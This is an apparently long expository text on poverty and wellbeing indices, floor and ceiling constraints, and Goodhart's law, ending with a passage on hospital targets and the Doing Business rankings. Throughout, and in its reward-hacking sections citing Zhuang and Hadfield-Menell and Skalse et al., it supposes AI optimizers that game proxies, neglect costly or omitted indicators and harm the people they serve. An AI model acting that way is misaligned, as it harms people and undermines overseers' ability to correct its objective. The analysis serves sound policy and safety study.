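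Alkire (2010) replied the next day, in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index defends her new baby*. If 30% of people are malnourished and 30% of children are out of school, an index built from individual households can show whether the same families have both problems, which separate indicators can't. Alkire compared two ethnic groups in Kenya. 96% of the Masai were poor, compared with 88% of the Somali, but poor Somali were deprived in 67% of the weighted indicators on average, compared with 62% for poor Masai. Multiplying the share of people who are poor by their average deprivation gives about 0.59 for each group. The poverty cutoff also excludes people with a single unusual deprivation, such as a self-made millionaire who never went to school.

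Alkire answered that the weights weren't buried, since anyone could see them, criticize them and recalculate the index with others. Following Sen, Alkire saw public argument over weights as an advantage, and pointed out that some aspects of poverty have no price. Adding up deprivations also needs weaker assumptions than adding up achievements, which is what the HDI does. Alkire, Foster and Santos continued the exchange the following year in a journal article, *Where did identification go?*

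Alkire has the stronger argument about overlap, because separate averages can't reveal it, however good the data. But publishing the weights doesn't answer Ravallion's example. A reader can see that a child's death has a weight of 1/6 and a dirt floor 1/18, and still not realize that three deprivations weighted like the floor count as much as the death.

An optimizer would also go further than Ravallion feared. Under the published weights, lacking electricity counts for a third as much as a child's death. But when a household is exactly at the poverty cutoff, an electricity connection lowers each member's counted score from one third to zero, because the household no longer counts as poor. Preventing a child's death in a household that would be poor either way reduces each member's score by only one sixth compared with what it would have been. For two such households of the same size, the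 connection therefore improves the index twice as much as saving the child's life. This ratio results from the cutoff and doesn't appear in the table of weights.

The World Bank has its own Multidimensional Poverty Measure. *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the eleventh edition, which covers 100 economies. Its three dimensions are education, basic infrastructure and monetary poverty, with the poverty line set at $3.00 a day. Including monetary poverty addresses the complaint that the MPI tracks incomes only indirectly, but it doesn't settle how to weight the dimensions.

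### Bhutan's happiness index and the use of counting in budgets

Counting can also measure how many people are doing well. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) index has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains, including health, time use, culture, governance and psychological wellbeing. Each indicator has a sufficiency level, and the government groups people by the weighted share of indicators in which they reach it, as Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) describe in *Beyond GDP*, a paper for the UN's Committee for Development Policy.

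| Share of indicators at a sufficient level | Group |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | Unhappy |
| 50% to 66.6% | Narrowly happy |
| 66.7% to just under 77% | Moderately happy |
| 77% or more | Deeply happy |

The index equals 1 minus a Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) built from the shortfalls. Government action focuses on people below 66.7%. Subjective indicators get less weight than objective ones in the same domain because people's frames of reference shift over time. In the 2022 results, some poorer regions had higher wellbeing than prosperous towns, partly because of stronger community bonds, which an index of income or schooling alone would have missed.

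A person can count as happy without reaching a sufficient level in every indicator. Alkire, Evans and Foster see this as room for pluralism, since people can want different lives, and someone without schooling may have taught themselves or done well anyway. But an optimizer would choose for people which indicators they go without. If it aimed to get everyone to a sufficient level in about two thirds of the indicators, it could work out which third is most expensive to improve and neglect those for the whole population. The index can't distinguish someone who chose to go without something from someone who lacks it because the optimizer found it too expensive to provide.

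More than 50 national statistics offices have adopted their own official MPIs, which Alkire, Evans and Foster say governments use to guide policy. Their clearest claim about budgets concerns Bhutan, where the government uses the GNH index to help decide how much money local areas get, and also to screen policies and design programmes. They give no figures showing how much this changed the allocations or whether it made people better off. Alkire and Foster created the method, and Alkire and Evans work at OPHI, which helps to produce the MPI. So their account is useful for learning how governments use counting indices, but it is weak evidence that using them improves people's lives.

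The MPI can fall quickly. According to UNDP, 33 of the 89 countries with trend data have at least halved their MPI in under 15 years. In Eswatini, the share of people in poverty fell from 38.7% to 8.0% over 15 years. China halved its MPI between 2010 and 2014, the fastest reduction on record. These trends don't show whether targeting the index contributed. Finding out would require comparing places that used it to allocate money with similar places that did not.

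### The case against dashboards and composites

Alkire, Evans and Foster want the UN to include a small set of counting measures in whatever it adopts to complement GDP. They propose the global MPI, a version of it with higher standards for middle-income countries, national MPIs, and eventually a global wellbeing index modelled on Bhutan's. They judge dashboards, composites and counting measures by eight criteria.

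| Criterion | What a measure should do |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Be easy to understand and show whether things are improving |
| Multiple indicators | Cover several aspects of poverty or wellbeing |
| People-centred | Use the same person's conditions in several dimensions |
| Standards-focused | Keep abundance at the top from hiding shortfalls at the bottom |
| Pluralism | Allow people to live well in different ways |
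| Policy relevance | Respond predictably when a component improves |
| Leaving no one behind | Identify groups that are falling behind |
| Sustainability | Not require the exhaustion of the planet's resources |

They find that dashboards don't set priorities and that composites usually hide who lacks what. They consider counting measures to meet all eight criteria. Their strongest point, about overlap, applies to almost every composite index in use, including the HDI.

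The claim about policy relevance is weaker. Alkire, Evans and Foster fault composites because the exchange rate between indicators varies with their levels. They correctly say that an MPI always improves when a poor person overcomes a deprivation, but the size of the improvement from the same electricity connection can differ by a factor of six, depending on whether the household crosses the poverty cutoff. The HDI's exchange rates at least change smoothly, so a small error in measuring one household can't make it the best or worst candidate for help.

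Their sustainability criterion is unusual because it concerns what happens to resources when a measure is "optimized for the current generation". Most composites keep rising as an indicator improves, until it reaches a cap. A counting index doesn't register improvements beyond modest standards, and *M*₀ can't go below zero. They conclude only that counting measures "might cohere with sustainability", which is weaker than saying that these measures meet the criterion. They also note that nobody currently checks whether everyone could reach the chosen standards on a shared planet.

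A system that could end poverty with few resources would then have no reason to use more, which is an advantage over an objective without an upper limit. But if the last few households are very hard to reach, the system would accept any amount of environmental damage to bring *M*₀ from 0.001 to zero, because the index doesn't count that damage. Preventing this damage would require a separate limit on what the system may use or destroy.

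## Floors and ceilings as constraints

A *floor* is a minimum that an indicator may not fall below, and a *ceiling* is a maximum it may not exceed, such as a limit on what a system may use or destroy. These thresholds appeal to people who distrust composite indices, because a floor under health doesn't seem to require anyone to say how many dollars a year of life is worth. But designers still have to tell the system what to do near the threshold, and different formulas lead to very different choices.

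### Four ways to write a threshold

Suppose the government in the four-policy example wants the highest arithmetic mean of the three scores, *M*, but also wants a floor *c* under each score. The total shortfall *S* adds up how far an option falls below the floors:

*S* = max(0, *c* − *h*) + max(0, *c* − *e*) + max(0, *c* − *y*)

For a ceiling, the designers reverse each subtraction. They can then use the floor in at least four ways.

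| Form | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Maximizes *M* among the options where *h*, *e* and *y* are all at least *c* |
| Lexical priority | Minimizes *S*, then maximizes *M* among the options that tie |
| Penalty | Maximizes *M* − *λS* |
| Target | Maximizes [min(*h*, *c*) + min(*e*, *c*) + min(*y*, *c*)] / 3 |

Lexical priority is named after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, a paper on social evaluation, builds a family of rules on an axiom that gives people below a threshold absolute priority. In the penalty formula, *λ* sets how much each unit of shortfall lowers the score. In the target formula, gains above *c* add nothing to the score, much as with the HDI's caps.

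| Rule | Floor of 0.40 | Floor of 0.55 | Floor of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | C | B | Nothing allowed |
| Lexical priority | C | B | B |
| Penalty, *λ* = 0.2 | C | C | C |
| Penalty, *λ* = 2 | C | B | B |
| Target | B, C and D tie | B and D tie | B |

If the floor is a hard constraint, a floor of 0.40 rules out policy A, whose income score is 0.30. Of the other three policies, C has the highest mean. A floor of 0.55 also rules out C, whose health score is 0.50, and leaves B and D. A floor of 0.65 rules out B as well, because its income score is 0.60.

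The penalty's effect depends on its rate, *λ*. With a floor of 0.55, the system chooses A if *λ* is below 0.083, C if it is between 0.083 and 1, and B if it is above 1. A rate above 1 therefore gives the same result as the hard constraint, but only for these four policies. If the system finds a policy with 0.975 for health, 0.975 for education and 0.45 for income, it will choose that policy over B unless *λ* is above 1.67. A fixed penalty can fail when a more capable optimizer finds more rewarding ways to break the limit.

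The target has a different weakness, which is that it gives no credit for gains above the floor. At a floor of 0.55, B and D both reach the target in every dimension, so it gives the system no reason to choose B, although B is better in every dimension. The target formula always equals *c* − *S*/3, so maximizing it is the same as minimizing the shortfall *S*.

### The shadow price of a floor

A constraint's *shadow price* is how much the best attainable value of the quantity being maximized would rise, per unit of loosening, if the designers loosened the constraint slightly.

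In the earlier budget example, the government starts from policy D with 30 million to spend. A gain of 0.01 costs 1.0 million in health and 1.2 million in education or income. A system that maximizes the arithmetic mean spends everything on health, which rises to 0.90. With a floor of 0.65 for income, which starts at 0.55, the system spends 12 million to reach the floor and the other 18 million on health, which rises to 0.78.

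Raising the floor by another 0.01 would take 1.2 million from health. Income would gain 0.010 and health would lose 0.012, so the mean would fall by about 0.00067. Dividing that loss by 0.01 gives a shadow price of 0.067. The system behaves as if the weight on income had risen by that amount, from 0.333 to 0.400, while the weight on health stayed at 0.333. A penalty with *λ* above 0.067 would also make the system meet the floor, but with a lower *λ* it would spend nothing on income. Some methods for training AI models use this connection by adjusting the penalty until the model meets the limit.

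If income became harder to raise, at 2.5 million for each 0.01, meeting the same floor would cost 25 million and leave health at 0.65. The implied weight on income would be 0.833, even though nobody had decided that income had become more than twice as important. When designers set a floor, they fix the level of a dimension and let costs determine its implied weight, whereas when they set weights, they let costs determine the levels.

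A floor therefore still allows trade-offs above it. An indicator below its floor has unlimited priority, so no gain in health can make up for an income score of 0.649. Once income is above the floor, its priority depends entirely on the maximand. If the maximand leaves income out, the system will let it fall to the floor in exchange for a gain in anything the maximand includes.

When the system chooses among a few separate options, raising the floor lowers the mean in jumps. In the four-policy example, raising the floor from 0.31 to 0.50 leaves the mean unchanged because the system chooses C throughout. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 switches the choice to B and lowers the mean by 0.05. Officials who picked 0.50 because it is a round number might want to know how much a small increase would lower the mean.

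### When nothing meets every floor

Constraints are *infeasible* when no option meets all of them, as with the floor of 0.65. Hard constraints then don't determine what the system should do, so the designers need a fallback. Three plausible fallbacks each lead to a different policy.

| Fallback | A | B | C | D | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total shortfall | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | B |
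| Most floors met, with ties going to the highest mean | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Income floor first, then the others | Misses | Misses | Meets | Misses | C |

A designer who chooses floors to avoid weighing health against income still has to weigh them, and may not notice until the system runs. A total shortfall adds missing health to missing income, so it depends on the goalposts just as a composite index does. Counting the floors met needs no common scale, but it treats A's income score, 0.35 below the floor, the same as B's, 0.05 below.

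Another fallback is to keep the current policy. This is usually safer if a person can step in quickly, but it doesn't help people who are already below a floor.

### How certain, and for whom?

The example has assumed perfect predictions. With real forecasts, designers have to say how likely an option must be to meet the floors. A *chance constraint* requires:

probability that *h*, *e* and *y* are all at least *c* ≥ *p*

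Suppose each true score differs from its forecast by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a floor of 0.40, policy C has a 97.7% chance of meeting every floor, and B has more than a 99.9% chance. If the required probability *p* is 95%, the system chooses C, and if *p* is 99%, it chooses B. If *p* is 100%, no policy qualifies, because a normally distributed error can always be large enough to put a score below the floor.

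If a policy has a 99% chance of meeting each of 35 independent thresholds, it has only a 70% chance of meeting them all. A chance constraint ignores the size of a breach, so a 1% risk of famine counts the same as a 1% risk of missing a nutrition standard by a few calories. Designers who care about the difference need to limit the expected shortfall as well, or set a second, lower floor that must be met with a much higher probability.

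Designers must also decide whose scores the floor applies to. In the two small societies from the previous section, average health was 0.60, so both would pass a floor of 0.55 on average health, although one person in each had a score of 0.30. Both would fail if the floor applied to each person. But in a country of millions, someone will be below almost any health floor whatever the government does, so a floor for each person would rule out every policy. Allowing 2% of people to fall below the floor makes the constraint feasible, but it also gives the system a reason to choose the 2% who are most expensive to help, such as people with rare diseases or in remote villages. Setting a separate limit for each region or group reduces this problem but adds constraints that may conflict.

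### The Doughnut

The best-known set of social floors and environmental ceilings is the "Doughnut", which the economist Kate Raworth introduced in 2012. Its inner ring is a social foundation below which people lack essentials. Its outer ring is an ecological ceiling based on the nine planetary boundaries, limits that Earth-system scientists have proposed for processes such as climate change and species loss. The "safe and just space" for humanity lies between the two.

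*Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Fanning and Raworth, 2025, *Nature*) presents the third version of the Doughnut. It has 22 social indicators in 12 dimensions and 13 ecological indicators in nine. Most of the social indicators measure the share of people below a minimum standard, and the goal is always zero.

| Threshold | 2000–2001 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
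| No one undernourished | 13% of people | 10% |
| No one without electricity | 21% of people | 8% |
| No one in a country where more than 25 in 1,000 children die before age five | 75% of people | 42% |
| No one under an autocratic regime | 46% of people | 71% |
| At most 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air | 370 | 416 |
| At most 62 million tonnes of nitrogen fertilizer a year | 134 | 193 |
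| At least 48 million km² of forest | 39 | 38 |
| At most 10 extinctions per million species-years | 100 | 100 |

The median social shortfall fell from 47% to 35% of the world's population between 2000 and 2022, while the median ecological overshoot rose from 75% to 96%. Eliminating the shortfalls by 2030 would require progress about five times as fast as before. For some ceilings, including those on carbon dioxide and extinctions, Fanning and Raworth say it may not be physically possible to get back below the limit by 2050. If the 35 thresholds were treated as hard constraints, they would therefore rule out every plan a system could propose for the coming decades.

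The world had crossed at least six of the nine planetary boundaries by 2022. Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Erde am Limit* (2026) reports that scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research count seven in their latest annual assessment, the most recent being ocean acidification in 2025. Pressure is still growing on all seven.

Some of the floors apply to countries as a whole rather than to individuals. If a country reduces child deaths from 100 to 30 per 1,000, the child mortality indicator doesn't change, but a reduction from 26 to 25 moves the country's whole population out of shortfall. Four other social indicators work the same way, including one for homicide. In the richest fifth of countries, 32% of people count as falling short on homicide because they live in the Bahamas or the United States, where the national rate is above the limit, even if their own town is safe.

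### What the Doughnut leaves undecided

Fanning, O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *The Social Shortfall and Ecological Overshoot of Nations*, tracked more than 140 countries from 1992 to 2015 with an earlier set of indicators. They found no country that met its people's basic needs at a sustainable level of resource use. In 2015 the average country achieved about 4 of 10 social thresholds, one more than in the early 1990s, and stayed within about 2 of 6 environmental limits, one fewer than in the early 1990s.

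It is hard to say whether the average country had improved, because the framework treats its goals as non-substitutable, so better schooling doesn't make up for overusing land. Under this rule, a country succeeds only by meeting every goal, which none does, and the rule doesn't rank the countries that fall short. Fanning and colleagues did plot average shortfalls against average overshoots to show where countries were heading, but warned readers not to take the averages as permission to trade one goal for another. An optimizer given those averages as its objective would make such trades.

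Fanning and Raworth's 2017 figures for three groups of countries show how much the missing ranking matters. They divided several of the global environmental limits into equal shares per person and compared each group's consumption, including imports, with those shares.

| Countries | Median social shortfall | Median ecological overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 40% | 60% | 1% |
| Middle 40% | 29% | 96% |
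| Richest 20% | 6.6% | 273% |

On these medians, a lexical rule would rank the richest countries highest if it put floors first and the poorest highest if it put ceilings first. If a designer adds the two columns instead, the ranking depends on how much a point of shortfall counts relative to a point of overshoot. The poorest countries come closest to the Doughnut if it counts less than about three times as much, the middle group if it counts between three and eight times as much, and the richest group above eight. Fanning and Raworth caution that the points are not directly comparable, because the social scale runs from 0 to 100 while the ecological scale starts from pre-industrial baselines defined differently for different boundaries.

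Even the ceilings are hard to add to one another. Overshoot measures how far an indicator has moved from its pre-industrial level, compared with how far the boundary allows it to move:

overshoot = (current level − pre-industrial level) / (boundary − pre-industrial level) − 1

For carbon dioxide, with a pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million, this gives an overshoot of (416 − 280)/(350 − 280) − 1, or 94%. For hazardous chemicals, it gives more than 3,100%, because the world makes almost 2 billion tonnes a year against a limit of 60 million. If a system minimized total overshoot, cutting production of those chemicals by 1% would count as much as removing 23 parts per million of carbon dioxide, half the rise since 2000.

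Minimizing the median overshoot would be no better. In the 2021–2022 data, the median indicator is the carbon dioxide concentration, so the extinction rate could halve or increase tenfold without changing the median. Fanning and Raworth chose medians to summarize a chart, and they work well for that.

The planetary boundaries do have a partial order of importance. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes climate change and biosphere integrity as "core" boundaries because they interact with the others, and puts climate change at the top since 2015. This order might help a system choose between two environmental limits, but not between a limit and electricity for 8% of the world's people. Fanning and Raworth acknowledge that the Doughnut has no directly traceable link between its social and ecological sides, and point to separate research on the materials needed to bring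 everyone up to a minimum standard. A system would need a model of those material needs to find out which floors and ceilings conflict.

### Who sets the limits and who may change them

The planetary boundaries are partly judgements about risk. Green (2021), in *Ecological limits*, distinguishes a *threshold* in the Earth system, the point at which a process such as an ocean current changes abruptly, from a *boundary*, the limit that people set to stay clear of it. Scientists don't know exactly where the thresholds are, so they placed the carbon dioxide boundary at 350 parts per million, the lower end of the uncertain range. Someone willing to accept more risk could place it higher. Other critics object that calling the boundaries non-negotiable takes decisions about acceptable risk out of politics.

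A boundary at the cautious end of the range already includes a safety margin. If a chance constraint also requires a system to be 99% sure of staying below that boundary, the system will be much more cautious than either the scientists or its designers intended.

The chemical indicator has by far the largest overshoot, but its ceiling is the least secure. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* argues that the effects of synthetic chemicals cannot be fully characterized in practice, and that the boundary needs a flexible system of several measures. The official boundary concerns chemicals released without adequate safety testing and has no numerical limit, so Fanning and Raworth used total production of hazardous chemicals instead and set the limit at 5% of all the chemicals made in 2000.

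Raworth "crowdsourced" the original social floors from the priorities of the world's governments (*Bounding the Planetary Future*). For the 2025 version, Fanning and Raworth looked for indicators with officially recognized minimum standards, among other criteria, and asked colleagues to review their draft. They take responsibility for the final list and don't claim that the reviewers were representative. Some floors, such as the homicide rate of 5 per 100,000, have no official standard behind them. The framework includes racial inequality, but there are no global data on it, so it can't yet serve as a constraint.

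Dividing a global ceiling among countries also requires choosing an accounting method. With equal shares per person in a single year, rich countries are responsible for about 50% of excess carbon dioxide emissions. Counting emissions over time raises their share to about 90%. Depending on the method, a system advising one government could calculate that the country's carbon budget is nearly untouched or was used up long ago.

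Thresholds also need to change as knowledge improves. *The Evolving Doughnut* (Raworth, 2025) documents three versions since 2012, and the data will now be updated annually. An AI system can usefully report a floor's shadow price to the people who set it, since they may have chosen the floor without knowing how much it would reduce the objective. But if officials lower a floor whenever its shadow price passes a certain level, they have turned it into a penalty with that level as *λ*. That may be sensible, but it gives up the protection a fixed floor was meant to provide. The decision to lower a floor should at least rest with people who don't get all their other advice from the system and don't benefit when it reports success.

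Some thresholds change when the data they are calculated from change. The Doughnut's poverty line is half of a country's median household income, with a minimum of $15 a day. If the median is $60 a day, someone living on $25 is below the line. If the median drops to $48, the line drops to $24 and the same person is above it with no increase in income. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP avoids this in its poverty indicator by fixing the line at a baseline.

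### Is there a level that counts as enough?

A hard floor combined with the arithmetic mean closely matches a position in moral philosophy called *sufficientarianism*. Harry Frankfurt gave its best-known statement in 1987, arguing that what matters morally is for each person to have enough, not for everyone to have the same. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* divides the position into a positive thesis, that there are especially weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and a negative thesis, that further questions of distribution lose their importance once everyone has enough. Many more people accept the positive thesis than the negative one.

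The positive thesis is persuasive for goods such as food. Going from starvation to an adequate diet is a different kind of change from going from a good diet to a better one, but an average counts them equally if the calories gained are the same. A floor also protects minorities, because the system can't offset the misery of a few people by making many others slightly more comfortable.

Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily integrity, and argues that states should give each person a constitutional right to a threshold level of each capability. Unlike a floor on a national average, such a right would belong to individuals, so anyone below the threshold would have a claim against the state even if others had gained more than that person lost.

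Critics of absolute priority object that it can sacrifice a large gain in one dimension for a small gain in another. In the earlier example of the government with 30 million to spend, suppose the income floor is 0.56, just above the starting score of 0.55, and raising income by 0.01 now costs the full 30 million. The system spends everything on that gain, although the same money would have raised health from 0.60 to 0.90. On the HDI's scales, this means forgoing more than 19 years of life expectancy for a 7% rise in income. The result can be even worse under a lexical rule, because the whole budget goes toward reducing the shortfall even when the floor is out of reach.

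A sufficientarian can reply that the designers set the floor too high. If the floor marks the point below which people starve, devoting all resources to reaching it may be right. That is a good reason to keep floors low and few, but it doesn't justify a sharp cutoff, because hunger gets worse gradually and no single calorie separates enough from too little. *Justice, Thresholds and Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021) defends sufficientarianism against this and several other common objections, including that it is absolutist and indifferent to how people fare relative to one another.

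*Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006) describes a softer kind of floor, "weak sufficientarianism", in which people below the threshold get extra priority that shrinks as they approach it and reaches zero when they get there. Penalizing the square of each shortfall has this effect, as in the poverty index *M*₂, which uses squared gaps. The system will then usually stop slightly short of the floor, because closing the last of the gap barely reduces the penalty. For most social indicators this seems better than a hard floor, since an income score of 0.54 is barely worse than one of 0.55. A hard ceiling is easier to defend for something that may collapse abruptly, such as an ice sheet.

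Philosophers also disagree about whether ceilings should apply to individuals. Breena Holland proposed "capability ceilings", such as a limit on driving cars that use a lot of fuel, because one person's freedom can damage the environment that others depend on. Peeters, Dirix and Sterckx replied, according to Green, that such ceilings are redundant because, if everyone has a right to the minimum, that right already rules out non-essential activities that push others below it. Green thinks this reply may be hasty, because a ceiling can also determine who should give up resources first when someone is below the floor.

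The redundancy argument works for an optimizer that plans for everyone at once and predicts every effect, but much less well for a system that approves one project at a time. For example, no single car pushes anyone below a floor, so the system would approve every car unless there were a ceiling on the total or on each driver.

### Violations without a metric

Rights differ in how well they fit a numerical floor. The High-Level Expert Group recognizes *progressive realization*, under which an assessment of whether a government has met its obligations takes account of its resources. This is a way to deal with floors that a country can't reach. A poor country isn't in breach merely because it couldn't afford to build hospitals, but it can be if it failed to use the resources it had. To apply this standard, a system would have to estimate what the government could have achieved, which is much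 harder than checking an indicator against a number.

The group's view that torture, forced disappearances and extrajudicial killings can't be meaningfully reduced to metrics raises a different problem. If designers set a ceiling of zero cases of torture in the country, every option could break it, because some official may torture a prisoner whatever policy the government adopts. If the fallback is to minimize the number of cases, the system would recommend torturing one prisoner to prevent the torture of two others. A ceiling above zero would be worse, because it would treat the first few cases as acceptable.

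A prohibition on the system's own conduct avoids this. If the system may not order, plan or assist torture, it can always comply by refusing, whatever anyone else does. The rule doesn't require a count of torture cases, and it can't conflict with another prohibition of the same kind, since refusing satisfies both. Someone must still decide whether a particular interrogation or prison regime amounts to torture, which is a job for courts and inspectors with access to the prisoners.

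## Gaming and omitted indicators under strong optimization

The four-policy example assumes that the scores for health, education and income are accurate and that nothing else matters. Real indicators contain errors and omit things that matter, and the problem gets worse once someone has a reason to raise the scores.

### Three ways a target goes wrong

Recording an ambulance response time of nearly nine minutes as under eight is *manipulation*, because the indicator improves while the thing it measures stays the same.

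A hospital can shorten its waiting list by keeping patients in tests longer before they join it. The recorded waits are accurate, but patients are treated no sooner, so the indicator no longer tracks how long they wait for treatment.

An eye clinic sees new patients sooner by postponing follow-up appointments, which its targets omit. New patients really do benefit, but follow-up patients wait longer for care.

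Goodhart's law covers all three. Writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, explain that people change their conduct when they know their data will be used to control them. Marilyn Strathern's better-known version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies her version to AI benchmarks.

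The three failures need different remedies. An auditor can catch a false ambulance time but would find nothing wrong with the waiting list or the eye clinic's figures.

How badly a proxy fails depends partly on how large its errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on selecting options with ever higher proxy scores. If extreme successes are more common than extreme errors, a very high score usually means a real success. If extreme errors are more common, a very high score mostly reflects error, and further optimization becomes useless or harmful. Manipulation makes the second case more likely. For example, a hospital would need many more surgeons to cut a year's wait to a day, but anyone with access to its records could falsely enter a one-day wait.

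### A model of what an index leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the third failure. In the model, people value *L* attributes of the world, and their true utility *U* rises with each of them. An AI system maximizes a proxy that covers only some of these attributes. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.

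Suppose people value health, education, income and community life (*n*) equally, so that *U* = *h* + *e* + *y* + *n*. The index leaves out community life. Resources limit the four scores as follows:

*h*² + *e*² + *y*² + *n*² ≤ 1

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a constraint of this form for a website that ranks content. It makes each further gain in an attribute more expensive than the last. If the system raises the three measured scores together, the results are:

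| Health, education and income (each) | Community life | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (start) | 0.72 | 1.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.95 |
| 0.58 | 0 | 1.73 |

The index rises at every step. True value also rises at first, because community life starts high and giving up a little of it allows larger gains elsewhere. Beyond 0.50, further losses in community life outweigh those gains, and beyond about 0.56 people are worse off than at the start. Anyone who tested the system only up to 0.50 would have concluded that the index worked.

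Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. This may do limited harm, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings true value below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. In the example, the loss stops at 1.73 because no more resources can be taken from community life once it reaches zero.

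Under the model's assumptions, the system raises the proxy as far as it can, and improving the measured attributes does nothing to improve the omitted ones. If better schools strengthen communities, leaving community life out of the index may do little harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that designers should test a proxy under the optimization pressure it will face in use.

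### What the remedies require

One remedy is to have the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in the index is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when there are many omitted attributes and some are unknown. Holding them constant can also block improvements. With community life fixed at 0.72, for example, the other three scores can't all rise above 0.40, and the country never reaches 2.00.

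The other remedy is for people to update the proxy as conditions change. At each step they choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the gain in true value per unit of resources. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the score. It starts at 1.25 for the measured attributes and 0.69 for community life. People should stop the system when all four attributes have the same sensitivity, 0.50.

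This works only if people can also see the omitted attributes and know how much each one currently matters. The system must also change the world slowly compared with how fast people react, leave them free to change its objective, and not waste resources. If it might waste them, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately. Data for several of the UN's proposed indicators take two to four years to arrive, so a system that relied on them would have to act very slowly.

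### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Designers might hope to find a simplified index that is safe however hard a system optimizes it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true objective *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true objective.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that when a system can choose any policy, including ones that mix actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two scores all policies equally. The same result holds when the system is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

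A proxy that ranks individual policies correctly can still misrank mixtures of them. Suppose the true objective is the arithmetic mean of the three scores and the proxy is education alone. Both rank the four policies A, C, B, D, so the proxy is safe for choosing a single policy. But if the government can adopt A in half the country and D in the other half, a system maximizing education would rank that mixture above C, because its average education is 0.75 and C's is 0.70. The mixture's true score is only 0.642, compared with 0.683 for C.

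If the list of policies is finite, a safe proxy that differs from the true objective always exists, though designers may not be able to identify it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two rooms is safe, but a robot rewarded only for the attic will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both of the others. Roughly, a proxy is safe only if the omitted items together matter no more than any single included item.

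The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no system would ever find that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, in which the proxy correlates with the true objective under some ordinary policy, and optimizing it counts as hacking only if the result is worse than that policy by the true objective. In the community example, stopping at 0.55 would not count as hacking, because the true value there is 1.95, still above the starting value of 1.92, but going on to 0.58 would.

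### Hospital waiting times in England

Governments that set targets face a similar problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares specifying an AI system's reward to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe.

From 2001, the Department of Health gave each English health care organization a star rating based on about 50 targets, and managers of poorly rated ones could lose their jobs. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as waiting more than a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares of patients on waiting lists who had waited that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

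Bevan and Hood found all three failures behind these numbers. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Managers at one hospital met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

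Accurate figures could mislead too. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes Marques and colleagues' study of hospital records from 2006 to 2009, which found that official waits had dropped sharply but total waiting time in hospital care had not, because patients with shorter official waits had spent longer being assessed before joining the list.

The strongest evidence for the targets comes from *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), which compared England with Scotland before and after England introduced them. The targets cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals gave planned treatment to more patients, with no apparent fall in emergency care or in the measures of quality the study examined. Propper and colleagues found that hospitals suspended patients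 or removed them from lists, but they found no sign that this harmed patients' health.

These findings are compatible. Twenty-five people at one hospital would barely change national averages, and Marques and colleagues studied a later period and a longer part of each patient's wait. The targets probably brought real gains and some serious hidden harm. In the model's terms, English hospitals may have been at the stage where the index and true value still rise together. Bevan and Hood's sources found gaming in 7% to 33% of organizations, so most managers apparently didn't push the numbers as far as they could, whereas a strict optimizer would.

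### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

From 2003 the World Bank scored countries on how much red tape small and medium-sized firms face, and ranked them. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2020) found in *The Power of Ranking* that governments changed their regulations in response. The World Bank stopped publishing the scores and rankings in September 2021, when it released an investigation by outside lawyers.

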